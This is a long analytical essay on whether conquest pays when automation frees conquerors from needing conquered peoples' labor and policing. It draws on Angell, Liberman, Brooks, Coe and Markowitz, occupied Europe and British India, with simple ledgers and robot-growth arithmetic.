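# Whether conquest pays when conquerors no longer need the cooperation of conquered peoples

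## What conquest costs and what conquerors have needed from the conquered

Conquest is the taking of another party's territory and assets by force in order to keep them. A conqueror who wants an income from a country needs people to farm its land, run its factories, collect its taxes and keep order. For most of history, nearly all of these people have had to come from the conquered population. They could work slowly, hide their grain or take up arms, and the expense of dealing with this resistance could consume all the income from the country. AI systems and robots may weaken this dependence. If they did nearly all the work and most of the policing, a conqueror could in principle draw an income from a country whose people refused to help, and conquests that would once have lost money might become profitable.

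The possibility matters most in a multipolar AI world, where several states, firms or AI systems hold advanced AI and none dominates the rest. Such a world may consolidate, with many independent powers reduced to a few or to one through conquest, merger or treaty. If conquest takes fewer resources, a strong power has less reason to prefer merger or treaty, although rivals usually have something to gain by settling rather than fighting.

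### Labor, administration and information

Before industrialization, conquest was profitable enough that rulers treated it as the ordinary way for a state to grow. The historian Bret Devereaux illustrates this with Rome in his essay *Teaching Paradox, Victoria II, Part II*. Richard Saller roughly estimates that roads, irrigation and similar investments raised Roman output per head by perhaps 25% over three centuries. Over the same period, conquest increased the population under Roman rule from about 5 million to more than 60 million. Conquest had a low opportunity cost, meaning that the soldiers, machines and money it used would not have earned much in their best other use.

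Rome could not use everything its sixty million subjects produced, though, because they ate most of what they grew. A conqueror can use only the surplus, which is the part of a territory's output that remains after paying for the inputs that produce it and for holding the territory. Holding cost, or occupation cost, is what the conqueror spends each year to garrison, police and administer what it has taken. The conquered can raise or lower both the surplus and the holding cost by giving or refusing collaboration. Collaboration here means any work, administration or policing that conquered people do for the conqueror, willingly or under pressure, and does not imply treason.

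Most obviously, a conqueror needs the labor of the conquered. Fields and mines yield nothing unless people work them, and people under guard can still work badly. Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, names strikes, sabotage and foot-dragging as ways a defeated population can shrink the surplus. A conqueror that kills or expels the workers ends their resistance but also loses their output, unless it has settlers to replace them, as the European colonists of North America did.

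Conquerors have also needed the conquered for administration, though this need is less visible. Administrators have to know who holds which field, what it yields and what tax it owes. Local officials already have the registers and speak the language, and they cost far less than officials from abroad.

Conquerors have also needed local people to identify resisters. A foreign soldier usually cannot tell a guerrilla from a farmer, but the farmer's neighbors can. A garrison without informers and local police has to guard everything or punish at random, and random punishment gives people who had stayed out of the fight a reason to join it.

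### British India

British rule in India depended on all of this help. According to Ewing's *Administering India*, the Indian Civil Service, which ran the country's 250 districts and filled most of the senior posts above them, never had more than 1,200 members. The population exceeded 300 million, so each officer was responsible for at least 250,000 people. Before the First World War, about 95% of these officers were European. On the eve of the war, the army in India had roughly 75,000 British soldiers, or one for every 4,000 inhabitants, and about twice as many Indian troops. Part of this army guarded the north-western frontier against outside enemies, so not all of its expense counts as a holding cost.

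Indians did most of the policing in British India. The police had about 310,000 men in 1920, and the officer corps above them had an authorized strength of 743 in 1924, including 77 Indians. To find out what villagers were planning, a British superintendent depended on constables who could talk to them.

Government pay in British India gives some idea of what collaboration was worth. In the first decades of the twentieth century, 8,000 European officials earned £13.9 million and 130,000 Indian employees earned £3.3 million, an average of about £1,740 each for the Europeans and £25 for the Indians. Europeans held the senior jobs, so these averages exaggerate what a British clerk would have cost. But filling the 130,000 Indian posts with Britons at £300 a year, the starting pay of an assistant commissioner under the scales that followed the rebellion of 1857, would have cost £39 million. That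 is more than twice what the European and Indian staff together received.

Reliance on local help also gave the helpers power. The rebellion of 1857 began as a mutiny among the Indian soldiers of the East India Company, which then governed much of India for Britain, and it came close to toppling British rule. In the twentieth century, Britain lost local help more gradually. Land taxes, on which the government's finances largely depended, became harder to collect after 1919. During the Quit India movement of 1942, a campaign of mass disobedience, revenue collectors had to fall back on military force, which costs more than collecting taxes with local cooperation and probably brings in less. By 1946–47 direct British control was disappearing from much of the countryside. Britain left for several reasons, including its exhaustion after the Second World War, so the case does not isolate the effect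 of lost collaboration.

### Norman Angell's claim

In November 1909 Norman Angell, production manager of the *Daily Mail*'s continental edition, published a pamphlet arguing that a modern nation could gain nothing by conquering another, even if it won completely. The book that grew out of it in 1910 became a best-seller. *The Great Illusion* (Angell, 1909) addressed the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany and the widespread belief in both countries that the winner of a war would take the loser's trade and colonies.

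Angell had two arguments, which the historian Martin Ceadel separates in 1914-1918-online's *Angell, Ralph Norman* (2015). One concerned finance. If a German army emptied the vaults of the Bank of England, where the other British banks kept their money, depositors would rush to withdraw and every bank would suspend payment. London cleared the world's bills, so foreigners holding bills drawn on London would find them worthless. Interest rates would jump in other capitals, share prices would fall, and German firms would fail along with British ones. Investors would also learn to avoid a government that had seized a bank's reserves. Angell expected German business to force its own government to give up the plunder. He cited as evidence the recent Wall Street crisis, which pushed the Bank of England's lending rate up to 7% and made London draw gold from seventeen countries to meet New York's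 needs.

Angell's other argument was that wealth lies in people and not in land. A state that annexes a province also annexes the people who own everything in it, and they keep their property, so "the conqueror gets nothing". A conqueror also cannot create wealth by force. Angell pointed to the despots of Central Asia, who could take whatever they saw, by torture if they liked, but whose subjects stayed poor because nobody would produce things only for the ruler to seize. He also argued that holding people down restricts the conqueror, and borrowed the philosopher Herbert Spencer's image of a savage leading home a captive on a rope. The captor has to keep hold of the rope, cannot chase game that crosses the path, and must find food for two.

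Angell's second argument depends on the first more than he acknowledged. His favorite example was Alsace-Lorraine, which Germany took from France in 1871. He said the annexation had not made a single ordinary German richer. But Germany left Alsatian property alone and had the province contribute to the imperial treasury on the same scale as the other German states. The example therefore shows what a conqueror gains when it chooses not to exploit a territory. To argue that exploitation would fail too, Angell had to rely again on the damage that confiscation does to credit. Later evidence partly contradicted him. Peter Liberman, whose work Brooks reviews, found that ruthless occupiers of industrial countries did extract a good deal of wealth.

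Angell also argued from bond prices that investors did not expect an invader to take the wealth of small, weakly armed states. Belgium's 3% bonds stood at 96 and Germany's at 82, while Norway's 3½% bonds stood at 102 and Russia's at 81. These prices are fair evidence that lenders did not fear confiscation. They are weaker evidence about what a conqueror could take, because bond prices also reflect how much a government owes and how well it manages its money, and because treaties protected some of the small states, as Angell acknowledged.

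Angell's preface describes his argument as "not that war is impossible, but that it is futile". When the First Balkan War broke out in 1912, Winston Churchill mocked those who had supposedly called the danger of war an illusion. Angell replied that the illusion lay in war's benefits, not its likelihood. He thought governments would keep fighting until they understood that they had nothing to win, and said that until then he would not cut Britain's defense budget "by a single sovereign". So the outbreak of war in 1914 did not refute him, though many people said it had. He also accepted that conquest had paid in the past, when Rome took slaves and tribute and the Normans took land. His claim covered rival industrial nations in fully settled territory, where division of labor had made each economy depend on the others.

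Norman Angell's *The Great Illusion* went through six versions in London between 1909 and 1938, according to *The founding text of International Relations?* (2010), and readers took it to be mainly about the fragility of international finance. Its neglected argument about people matters more for automation, because a conqueror that does not need the population to work has less to lose by dispossessing it.

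### A ledger

A small set of accounts with made-up figures helps to distinguish these claims. The unit can be billions of dollars or anything else.

| Line | Amount |
|---|---|
| Output before the war | 100 a year |
| Output under occupation | 70 a year |
| Keeping the workers | −45 a year |
| Holding cost | −15 a year |
| **Surplus** | **10 a year** |
| Value today of that surplus, at 5% | 200 |
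| Cost of the war | −150 |
| Penalties from outsiders | −80 |
| **Net result of conquest** | **−30** |

Output falls from 100 to 70 because of war damage, broken trade links and people who work badly or not at all. The 45 pays for the food, housing and wages needed to keep the remaining work going. The cost of the war includes the opportunity cost of the soldiers and equipment. The penalties include sanctions, lost trade and the more expensive credit that Angell had in mind.

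The surplus arrives every year but the war costs money now, so to compare them we have to discount future payments to their value today. At an interest rate of 5%, somebody who wants 10 next year need only lend 9.52 today, so a promise of 10 next year is worth 9.52 now. The same 10 is worth 6.14 if it comes in ten years and 0.87 if it comes in fifty. Summed over all future years, a payment of *s* every year at an interest rate *r* is worth *s*/*r* today. Here that is 10/0.05, or 200. A conqueror who instead put 200 in the bank at 5% would also receive 10 a year.

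The result depends heavily on the discount rate and on how long the conqueror stays. At 10%, the same surplus is worth only 100. At 5%, it is worth about 125 if the conqueror is driven out after twenty years. A conqueror who expects a revolt should therefore value the territory less than one who feels secure.

Angell's dispute with a critic in the *Daily Mail* involved the same conversion between capital value and annual income. The critic valued Alsace-Lorraine at $330 million in cash and credited it with revenue of $40 million a year. Angell answered that at German interest rates $330 million corresponded to about $15 million a year, which implies a rate of roughly 4.5%. At that rate, $40 million a year would be worth about $880 million, so the critic's two numbers could not both be right. The province actually paid the imperial treasury about $5.6 million a year, worth perhaps $123 million.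 Even this was not surplus, because by Angell's estimate holding the province cost Germany "many more millions" than it paid.

Most of the disagreement about whether conquest pays is over which costs and gains to count. Brooks explains that Liberman deliberately left out the costs of fighting and of sanctions imposed by other states, and conceded that conquest typically loses money when they are included. Counted his way, the ledger shows a gain of 200, so conquest pays. He also set aside strategic gains, such as disarming a dangerous neighbor, which the ledger omits too. A power that fears its rival might accept a loss of 30 to be rid of it.

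Automated production, in which machines and AI systems do nearly all the work people used to do, would first change the 45 spent on the workers' keep. The conqueror would have to pay for electricity, spare parts and computing instead. Automated production might also raise output above 70, since machines do not go on strike, though their former owners may wreck them or lock the conqueror out. Automated policing, in which machines handle surveillance, guarding and repression with few human personnel, would change the 15 spent on policing. It would also raise output if it prevented sabotage.

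These are all yearly amounts, and at 5% each 1 saved per year adds 20 to the value of the conquest. The conqueror in the ledger would break even if its yearly surplus rose from 10 to 11.5. Neither kind of automation directly reduces the 150 or the 80. Angell's financial argument therefore still holds where his argument about people fails. A conqueror with fully automated factories may still need to borrow, buy components and sell abroad, and foreigners can refuse to deal with it.

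## What occupiers of industrial countries gained, 1914 to 1989

When Angell wrote, no modern army had occupied an industrial country to strip it of its wealth, but several did later in the century. The political scientist Peter Liberman used these occupations to test whether a conqueror can profit from such a country. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (Liberman, 1996), he argued that ruthless invaders can, because they can repress opposition and compel the defeated to collaborate. He had first made the argument in an article, *The Spoils of Conquest* (Liberman, 1993).

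The book covers five cases:

- the German occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg, 1914–18
- the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr and Rhineland, 1923–24
- the Japanese empire in East Asia, 1910–45
- the German occupation of Western Europe, 1940–44
- Soviet control of Eastern Europe, 1945–89

Liberman argued that the more ruthless an occupier is, the less resistance it meets. He rejected what he called the quagmire view, which most scholars of the time accepted. In this view, modern peoples are too nationalistic to exploit, and the cost of their resistance consumes the surplus.

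He left the cost of the war and of retaliation by other states out of his accounts to isolate whether occupation itself makes money. If it loses money, would-be conquerors have little to gain even when nobody opposes them. If it makes money, peace depends on the other costs, and states have to maintain their armies and alliances to keep aggression expensive.

Alex Danchev, a professor of international relations, objected in *Vassals can be good for you* (Times Higher Education, 1996) that defining profit this narrowly is misleading. He quoted Liberman's own list of the consequences this definition omits. Germany's invasion of Belgium brought Britain into the First World War. Hitler's conquests ended in the defeat and dismemberment of Germany, and Japan's led to war with the United States. Soviet control of Eastern Europe provoked the formation of NATO and an expensive arms race. When these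 consequences are counted, most of these conquests were disasters for the conqueror. Liberman's finding is about how much a conqueror can gain from territory it has already won.

### Why modern societies might be easier to coerce

The most obvious reason to conquer an industrial country is that it has more to take. Its people are rich enough to lose a large part of their income and still be able to work, whereas people in a poor country eat most of what they produce, as Rome's subjects did.

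Liberman also thought that industrial workers are less able than peasants to refuse an occupier. A peasant who quarrels with the authorities may still have a field and a store of grain, but a machinist in a city depends on wages and, in wartime, on a ration card. An occupier that controls both can tell the machinist to work or starve. As farming employs fewer people, this threat applies to more of the population.

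Better transport and communications also help an occupier find out about resistance sooner and send police to punish it. Other scholars had argued that modern information technology favors resisters, who can use photocopiers and personal computers to spread forbidden ideas. Liberman answered that bar codes, miniature microphones, video cameras and computerized data banks have "more Orwellian than libertarian applications". His cases cannot settle this point, because the occupiers he studied had telephones, railways and card files, and most had lost their conquests before computers were widely used.

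### Western Europe, 1940 to 1944

The German occupation of Western Europe is Liberman's strongest case, and later historians have measured it in detail. Germany badly needed outside help because its civilian workforce fell from 39 million in 1939 to 29 million in 1944 as the army took more men. Hein Klemann, in a chapter of Broadberry and Harrison's *The Economics of the Second World War* (2020), estimates that all of occupied Europe contributed 118.2 billion Reichsmarks (RM), including booty and forced labor, or 28.6% of what Germany spent on the war. Scherner and White's *Paying for Hitler's War* gives a similar range of a quarter to a third.

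Germany got much of this by buying goods that the occupied countries themselves paid for. Since the early 1930s it had traded with many countries through clearing agreements, which settled accounts without gold or foreign currency. Suppose a Belgian factory sold machine parts to a German firm. The German firm paid Reichsmarks into a blocked account, which the Belgians could not freely draw on. The Belgian central bank then created new francs to pay the factory, and kept a claim on Germany of doubtful value. Occupied governments also had to pay occupation charges, which the Germans largely spent on local goods and services. In both cases the sellers were paid, and the whole country bore the loss through inflation and public debt.

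For a business, working for Germany could therefore look much like working for any other customer. Western Europe's economies boomed from late 1940 until the autumn of 1941, and that year the region reached full employment for the first time since 1929. Danish companies earned good profits, which Danes preferred not to discuss after the war. Dutch industry had substantially more capacity in 1945 than in 1940. The boom faded when coal and raw materials ran short, but by then much of Western European industry was producing for Germany. According to Scherner and White, France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output. Denmark, which Germany treated more leniently for political reasons, delivered about a tenth.

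France contributed the most in total. The armistice of June 1940 left a French government at Vichy in charge of the civil administration and made it pay for the German army of occupation. Germany set the charge at 20 million marks a day. Marcel Boldorf and Jonas Scherner have shown that a considerable share of this money went to the war on the Eastern Front, so France was paying well over what the occupation cost Germany. By 1943 half of the French workforce worked for the German war effort.

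Vichy also gave Germany far more money and manpower than the armistice required, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, a summary of research by the economists Filippo Occhino, Kim Oosterlinck and Eugene White. In 1941 Vichy's leaders expected Britain to surrender soon and wanted a good position for France in a German-controlled Europe.

*How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2008) ranks Vichy France's payments to Germany among the largest international transfers ever made. The three economists compare them with the reparations Germany paid after the First World War. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2008), which reports the comparison, Germany paid the Allies 83% of one year's output between 1923 and 1931. Vichy paid much more than this in about four years, which implies an average of over 20% of French output a year.

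They also estimated what the payments cost French households, using a growth model, which describes mathematically how an economy divides its output between consumption and investment over time. A country can meet a sudden demand partly by borrowing and letting its factories run down, so some of the burden falls on later years. An earlier version of the study, *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006), found that the payments required a 16% cut in consumption for twenty years. That figure excludes the further harm from drafting French workers to Germany and from wage and price controls. After the Liberation, inflation wiped out much of Vichy's debt, which moved part of the cost onto the people who held it.

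Occhino and his co-authors concluded that France's payments to Germany were probably the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact". Klemann's figures cast some doubt on this. France contributed RM955 per head, against RM1,667 for the Netherlands and RM2,379 for Norway. At the Dutch rate, France would have contributed another RM30 billion. Klemann does not think sabotage explains the gap. French factories lacked coal and raw materials, and the Nazi leadership would not send them any because it insisted on supplying Germans first. The two findings are compatible if France was giving about as much as it could with the coal it had. In that case, Germany could have taken more from France if it had first supplied French factories with more coal and raw materials.

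Liberman estimated that, overall, a conquered country is worth about half as much economically as a committed ally. Klemann's figures allow a rough check. Germany itself paid about RM295 billion of the cost of its war. The occupied West, whose prewar economy was 86% as large as Germany's, contributed RM75.6 billion, not counting booty and forced labor. Relative to the size of its economy, the West therefore contributed about 30% as much as Germany. Adding all the booty and forced labor taken anywhere in Europe, which greatly overstates the West's share, would raise this to about 40%. Germany held the West for only about four years of the war, so the rate during the occupation was somewhat higher. But some of the money went to garrisons and fortifications, which were costs of holding the territory. Half of an ally's contribution therefore looks like the upper end of what Germany obtained from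 the West. The same calculation for occupied Eastern Europe gives about 5%.

### Belgium and the Ruhr

Liberman found that not every occupation paid. Extraction fell short of expectations in Belgium during the First World War and in the first phase of the Ruhr occupation, and he blamed both failures on a lack of ruthlessness. Invaders who hold back from coercion, whether for moral, diplomatic or economic reasons, meet enough popular opposition to defeat them.

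The German army was ruthless in its 1914 invasion of Belgium, killing thousands of civilians, but Germany was less willing to keep coercing people until they worked. Many Belgian workers refused jobs that would help the German war effort. They could refuse because an American-led relief commission was shipping food into the country, and Britain let it through the naval blockade. In late 1916 Germany began deporting unemployed Belgians to work in its factories. The deportations caused an outcry abroad, including in the United States, which was still neutral, and Germany stopped them within months.

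In January 1923 French and Belgian troops marched into the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel district, to collect overdue reparations. Miners, railwaymen and officials refused to work for them. The German government, which still ruled the rest of the country, printed money to pay the strikers. For months the occupiers got little coal. Then hyperinflation destroyed the German currency, and in September the government called off the resistance. Mine owners soon agreed to deliver coal to the occupiers, and the occupation began to yield more.

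These events fit Liberman's explanation, but they also fit a simpler one. In both places people could refuse to work because somebody outside the occupier's control was feeding or paying them. Resistance in the Ruhr collapsed when the money became worthless, and it probably would have done so even if the French had not become harsher. The threat of starvation works only if the occupier controls the food. In the Second World War Germany controlled most of the food and wages in the countries it held, and no neutral power could restrain it.

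### The Japanese and Soviet empires

Japan had longer to exploit its conquests. It annexed Korea in 1910, seized Manchuria in 1931, and built railways, mines and heavy industry in both. Investing like this means taking less at first in order to take more later, which makes sense only if the conqueror expects to stay. Japan lost the whole empire in 1945. Korea was still a farming country when Japan annexed it, so the case is weaker evidence of what happens when a conqueror seizes an economy that is already industrial.

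Soviet control of Eastern Europe, which lasted more than forty years, is the only one of Liberman's cases from after the Second World War. Brooks considers it by far the weakest. He accepts that the Soviet Union took a great deal out of East Germany just after the war, but says it got very little from the other countries it occupied. Later, the empire cost the Soviet Union money. A study by RAND, an American research institute, put the cost as high as 3% of Soviet output in 1980. That figure includes commitments outside Europe. Eastern Europe accounted for 64% of it, or about 1.9% of Soviet output.

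Much of the cost consisted of subsidies, some of them hidden in the prices at which the Soviet Union traded with its allies. Moscow tried to reduce them in the 1980s without much success. In 1988 a report that put them at $17 billion a year shocked the Soviet premier, Nikolai Ryzhkov.

Liberman did not deny that the subsidies were large, but he argued that they were much smaller than what the East European countries spent on their own armed forces, which served the Soviet alliance. If Moscow would otherwise have had to pay for those forces itself, the empire was still profitable. He also judged that control had taken little effort, since East European workers seldom went on strike and the Soviet army had to intervene on a large scale only three times.

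Brooks disputes both parts of this answer. Liberman had said he would leave strategic benefits out of his accounts, and an allied army is one. Such an army was not clearly worth much either. After Soviet troops invaded Hungary and Czechoslovakia, few people expected soldiers from those countries to fight hard for Moscow. Most East European forces were also weak. East Germany's were the exception, but in a war with NATO they would have had to kill West Germans. Control may not have been cheap either. East Europeans may have stayed quiet because so many Soviet soldiers were stationed among them, or because the subsidies kept living standards up, and in that case the troops and the subsidies were part of the cost of control.

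Brooks has the stronger argument. Germany could buy shells and trucks with French money whatever the French thought of the war, but the value of a Polish division to Moscow depended on whether it would fight. The cost of holding Eastern Europe is harder to settle, because the same Soviet divisions faced NATO and deterred revolt, and nobody can say how many Moscow would have kept there for either purpose alone. Soviet leaders came to see the empire as an expensive burden, which Brooks names as a principal reason they gave it up. Liberman acknowledged that his verdict could "hardly be considered definitive" while archives in the region were still opening. According to Brooks, the Soviet evidence that emerged later strengthened the case that the empire lost money.

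### Are easy conquests also easy to hold?

Brooks's other objection is to how Liberman selected his cases. Liberman studied only cases in which a conqueror won, gained firm control and then tried to extract wealth. This leaves out countries that fought off their invaders, and people who fight hard against an invasion would probably also resist an occupation. France fell within weeks in 1940 and then gave Germany relatively little trouble. Brooks suspects that if Germany had conquered Britain, the determination that made the country hard to invade would also have made it hard to exploit. He also mentions Vietnam between 1946 and 1975 and Afghanistan between 1979 and 1989, where foreign armies never had enough control to try to extract much wealth.

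The objection is sound, although a country that is conquered quickly may still resist strongly afterward. Yugoslavia surrendered eleven days after Germany invaded in April 1941, then produced one of the largest partisan movements of the war. Armies can collapse because of bad generals or old equipment, so their defeat is little guide to what civilians will do later. Vietnam and Afghanistan were also poor farming countries, where people are less vulnerable to the threat of losing their jobs and going hungry, so they do not contradict Liberman's claim about industrial countries.

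The bias weakens the claim that a ruthless occupier could exploit any modern society. It matters less for predicting what actual conquerors will gain, since they too prefer weak targets. Brooks calls the book a useful corrective because it showed that scholars cannot assume modern nations will resist. He argues that conquest has become less rewarding in the richest countries because of changes in how firms organize production across borders, an explanation that applies even where nobody resists.

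### What occupiers could not do without

Even the most ruthless of these occupiers relied on the people they had conquered, whom they could force to cooperate but had no way to replace.

Germany left most of the policing of France to the French. Vichy had about 100,000 police officers, according to Yad Vashem's *French Police*, and they enforced the measures against Jews as well as fighting crime and keeping order. Paris officers took part in the mass arrests of July 1942, which caught thousands of the city's Jews. The following year they registered Jews for deportation and confiscated their property. Without them, Germany would have needed a large force of its own officers who spoke French and knew the neighborhoods, at a time when it was short of men.

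This help was not fully reliable. Some Paris police officers warned Jews of the coming arrests. Vichy's leaders knew that the police they had inherited from the previous republic would hesitate to carry out some repressive orders, so they built up additional forces, including a mobile reserve of about 12,500 men. According to Pôle Jean Moulin, a French history site, the reserve began by guarding official buildings and internment camps. From 1943 it took part in increasingly brutal operations against the Resistance. From February 1944 some of its members served in firing squads, while others joined the Resistance groups they were supposed to hunt.

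Factory work depended on cooperation too, and Germany lost output when it relied on force alone. From 1942 it took young men from Western Europe to work in German factories, and later its agents seized people at cinemas, at football matches and in the street. For each man they caught, two went into hiding. Klemann concludes that this forced recruitment did much more damage to the occupied economies than it brought Germany in labor. Farmers and traders meanwhile hid part of what they produced. In the Netherlands, secret production made up a fifth to a quarter of farm output. Scherner and White, however, do not think that such evasion greatly impeded the occupiers.

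Eastern Europe shows most clearly how little an occupier gains from violence alone. Before the war, output per head in the West was a little over twice that of the East. During the war, the East contributed RM90 per head to Germany, a thirteenth of the West's RM1,170. Wealth explains only a small part of this difference. The front moved back and forth across the East, and armies took what they needed and wrecked what they could not carry. The Nazis also regarded Slavs as inferior, and they denied rations to people who did not work for Germany. Economic hardship killed 6.7% of the prewar population of Eastern Europe, by Klemann's count, against 0.6% in the West. The Czech lands were an exception because Germany needed their coal, steel and machinery. It gave their people the largest official rations in occupied Europe, and Czech industry kept producing.

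So occupiers gained from ruthlessness only when they used it to keep people at work, and fed them well enough to do it. Liberman wrote that if the Allies had not come and the German army had stayed loyal and brutal, Western Europeans "might still be working for the Nazis today". Four years of occupation cannot prove this, but they do show that people's willingness to cooperate depended partly on how long they expected the occupier to last. Vichy was most generous in 1941, when it thought Germany had won. On August 19, 1944, with Allied armies approaching, police officers in Paris seized their own headquarters and began shooting at the Germans.

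## Why conquest stopped paying for rich states

When Germany occupied France in 1940, the French economy's factories, their workers and most of the firms that owned them were in France, where Germany could give them orders. Since the Soviet Union took control of Eastern Europe later that decade, no state has conquered and kept an advanced industrial country. Nuclear weapons and a legal norm against conquest partly explain this, because they make aggression more dangerous. Political scientists have also proposed economic reasons. Rich countries may now yield less to a conqueror, and rich conquerors may give up more by fighting.

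### What a conqueror can still take

Brooks traces the lower yield to four changes in production since the Second World War.

Conquering one country captures less of an industry now that production has spread across borders. A conqueror who seized a country with a car industry used to get nearly everything it needed to build cars. By the 1990s, the engine might come from one country, the body panels from a second and the suspension from a third. A conqueror who held only the transmission factory would have to build new plants for the other parts, refit old ones or buy the parts abroad. It could try to sell transmissions to the car company, but the company would worry about bombing, confiscation and sanctions, and would gradually move its orders elsewhere. The company could move its profits abroad even faster. When Iraqi forces searched the computers of Kuwait City's banks in August 1990,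 they found that the money had already been transferred abroad electronically.

This spreading has gone furthest in industries such as electronics, computing and machinery, which a conqueror would most want because they add to its military strength. But Brooks acknowledges that if a captured factory makes something essential that few others can make, its new owner can charge a high price until customers find another supplier. Advanced computer chips are the best current example, since a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most powerful ones. Even so, a chip factory also needs parts and servicing that foreign suppliers could withhold.

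Technology has spread across borders too, because firms increasingly develop it in alliances. In 1992 IBM, Siemens and Toshiba agreed to share the cost of developing a new memory chip. By one count, such agreements in information technology and biotechnology rose from fewer than 7 a year in the early 1970s to 271 a year in the mid-1980s. A conqueror may therefore capture only part of a technology, while the foreign partners keep the rest and look for a safer ally. The conqueror may also bomb laboratories that its own companies depend on.

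Knowledge-based work poses different problems for a conqueror. Brooks doubts that the flight of skilled people, which other scholars had suggested, would matter much, since a fast and ruthless invader can close the borders. He puts more weight on the difficulty of making skilled people productive under occupation. A guard can see whether a miner is digging, but can't easily tell whether an engineer who has produced nothing all week is refusing to work or thinking about a difficult problem. The occupier will probably respond with closer supervision, which research on firms and states suggests reduces innovation. Looting is also harder. The Soviet Union took many German scientists back with it after the war, but no conqueror can move a whole skilled workforce, and much modern machinery is of little use without the people trained to run it.

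New products also need investors who will risk losing their money. Investors hold back when a government might seize the results, and they trust an invader least of all. The economist Mancur Olson called such a ruler a "roving bandit", with a short time horizon and no courts or voters to restrain it. The conqueror could pay for the research itself, but then its own industries would have less capital.

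The growth of foreign investment has given states a cheaper way than conquest to get the same assets. By 1989 American companies had acquired a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations without an army or an occupation government. Worldwide, yearly investment in foreign businesses rose from about $60 billion in 1985 to $315 billion in 1995. But rival powers are often unwilling to sell each other the firms that matter most to their security.

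Brooks does not claim that any of these changes is decisive alone. He concedes that there are too few recent conquests of advanced countries for a strong test, so his case is mostly deductive. Several of his arguments assume that skilled people are scarce. A conqueror whose own AI systems could do the engineers' work would not need to supervise or reassure them, though it would still have trouble with foreign suppliers.

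### Why productive states leave oil fields alone

Powerful countries no longer seize even oil fields, which lack the features that make a modern economy hard to exploit. An oil field can't be moved out of a conqueror's reach, its value doesn't depend on the ideas of the conquered people, it needs few workers, and its oil sells almost anywhere. *Crude Calculations* (Coe and Markowitz 2021) attributes the end of these seizures to the productivity of the would-be conquerors.

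Higher productivity raises the opportunity cost of each worker or machine that a state sends to war, because each would have earned more at home. But it also means that the state can win with fewer of them, because each one fights better. Suppose a conquest requires *M* units of military work, and each worker or machine does *m* units and would have earned *c* in civilian use. The conquest then takes *M*/*m* workers or machines, and its total opportunity cost is *cM*/*m*. This cost rises when *c* grows faster than *m*, and falls when *m* grows faster.

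For example, a conquest might require 1,000 assets that would each have earned 5 in civilian use, for a cost of 5,000. If civilian productivity then triples and military productivity doubles, the conquest requires only 500 assets, but each would have earned 15, so the cost rises to 7,500. If instead military productivity triples and civilian productivity doubles, the cost falls to about 3,300.

Which of these happens depends on what a society tries to invent. Coe and Markowitz document that since at least 1950, most investment in innovation has had civilian aims. They therefore expect conquest to have become less profitable as states became more productive.

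Coe and Markowitz tested this on the oil and gas of the Persian Gulf, which they call "a very tempting target", by comparing two potential conquerors with very different productivity, the United States and Iraq. They estimated that higher productivity let a conqueror win with fewer assets, but that this did not make up for the greater value of each asset at home. They found the net loss large enough to make conquest generally unprofitable for today's highly productive states.

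Nobody can know exactly what these conquests would have cost, so Coe and Markowitz estimated bounds from cost analyses of comparable wars. These include several studies of the American war in Iraq and Kamran Mofid's book on the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s. Bounds are enough because the question is only whether conquest would have been profitable. If it loses money even when costs are assumed to be low and benefits high, more precise estimates would not change the answer.

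The benefits are also uncertain, because they depend on oil prices over many years. The price of crude more than quadrupled between 2003 and mid-2008, and a lasting rise of that size would make the same oil fields worth far more to a conqueror.

The choice of comparable wars matters too. In Iraq after 2003, the United States tried to build a new government and army for the whole country. A conqueror that wanted only the oil might fence off the fields and leave the cities alone, which could cost much less. Iraq borders Kuwait, while American forces had to cross an ocean, so some of the gap between the two results probably reflects distance rather than productivity. Iraq could also profit only if it kept Kuwait, and a coalition led by the United States drove it out within seven months of the invasion.

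The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. Still, it is striking that the country that attempted conquest was the poorer one and had the weaker army.

### States that live off land

A wider historical study, *Productive Pacifists* (Markowitz, Mulesky and colleagues, 2020), supports this. It measured how much states have depended on land rents over the past 200 years. Land rents are income from owning territory, such as farmland, mines or oil fields, rather than from making things. States that depended more on land rents were more likely to compete militarily for territory. This was true of democracies as well as autocracies, so becoming a democracy does not seem to remove the incentive.

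The relationship held across 160 regression models, which suggests that the result does not depend on one convenient choice of method. But the models were not independent tests, because they all drew on the same two centuries of history. It is also harder to tell cause from effect. For instance, states that are good at seizing land may end up living off it.

The share of land-oriented states has fallen worldwide, which Markowitz and colleagues offer as a plausible explanation for the decline of large conquests. If they are right, large conquests could become more common again, because a state that went back to getting most of its income from territory would have a strong reason to want more of it.

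### Robots at war and robots at home

Advanced AI would strengthen both effects in Coe and Markowitz's account. A robot that can guard a captured factory can probably also work in a factory at home. If robots can build robots, then a state that sends one to war also gives up the copies it would have helped to make.

Suppose a power sends 100 robots to a war that lasts six months and destroys half of them. The robots build nothing while they fight. How many rival robots must the power capture to be no worse off than if it had stayed at home?

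| Time for robots to double at home | 100 robots left at home become | Robots the war must capture |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 104 | 54 |
| One year | 141 | 91 |
| Six months | 200 | 150 |
| One month | 6,400 | 6,350 |

When growth is slow, a war is worth fighting if the attacker captures slightly more than the war destroys, but if the number of robots doubles every month, the attacker has to capture more than sixty times as many robots as it sent.

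However, fast growth mainly makes long wars expensive. Even an attacker that doubled every month would forgo only about 7% growth in a three-day war. Captured robots multiply too, so a quick victory over a fast-growing rival would bring a fast-growing prize. But a conquest that pays a fixed income would lose most of its value. In the ledger at the start, a surplus of 10 a year was worth 200 at an interest rate of 5%. If one machine could become two within a year, nobody would lend for much less than 100% interest, and the same surplus would be worth only 10, far too little to justify a war that cost 150.

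Growth may be much slower than this. Most economists do not expect AI to speed it up greatly. In a RAND growth model covering 2025 to 2045, AI agents able to work independently could add about 3.8 percentage points to annual growth. If interest rates rose by the same amount, from 5% to 8.8%, the ledger's surplus would be worth 114. That would discourage conquest somewhat, but an attacker that expected large savings on soldiers and police might still profit.

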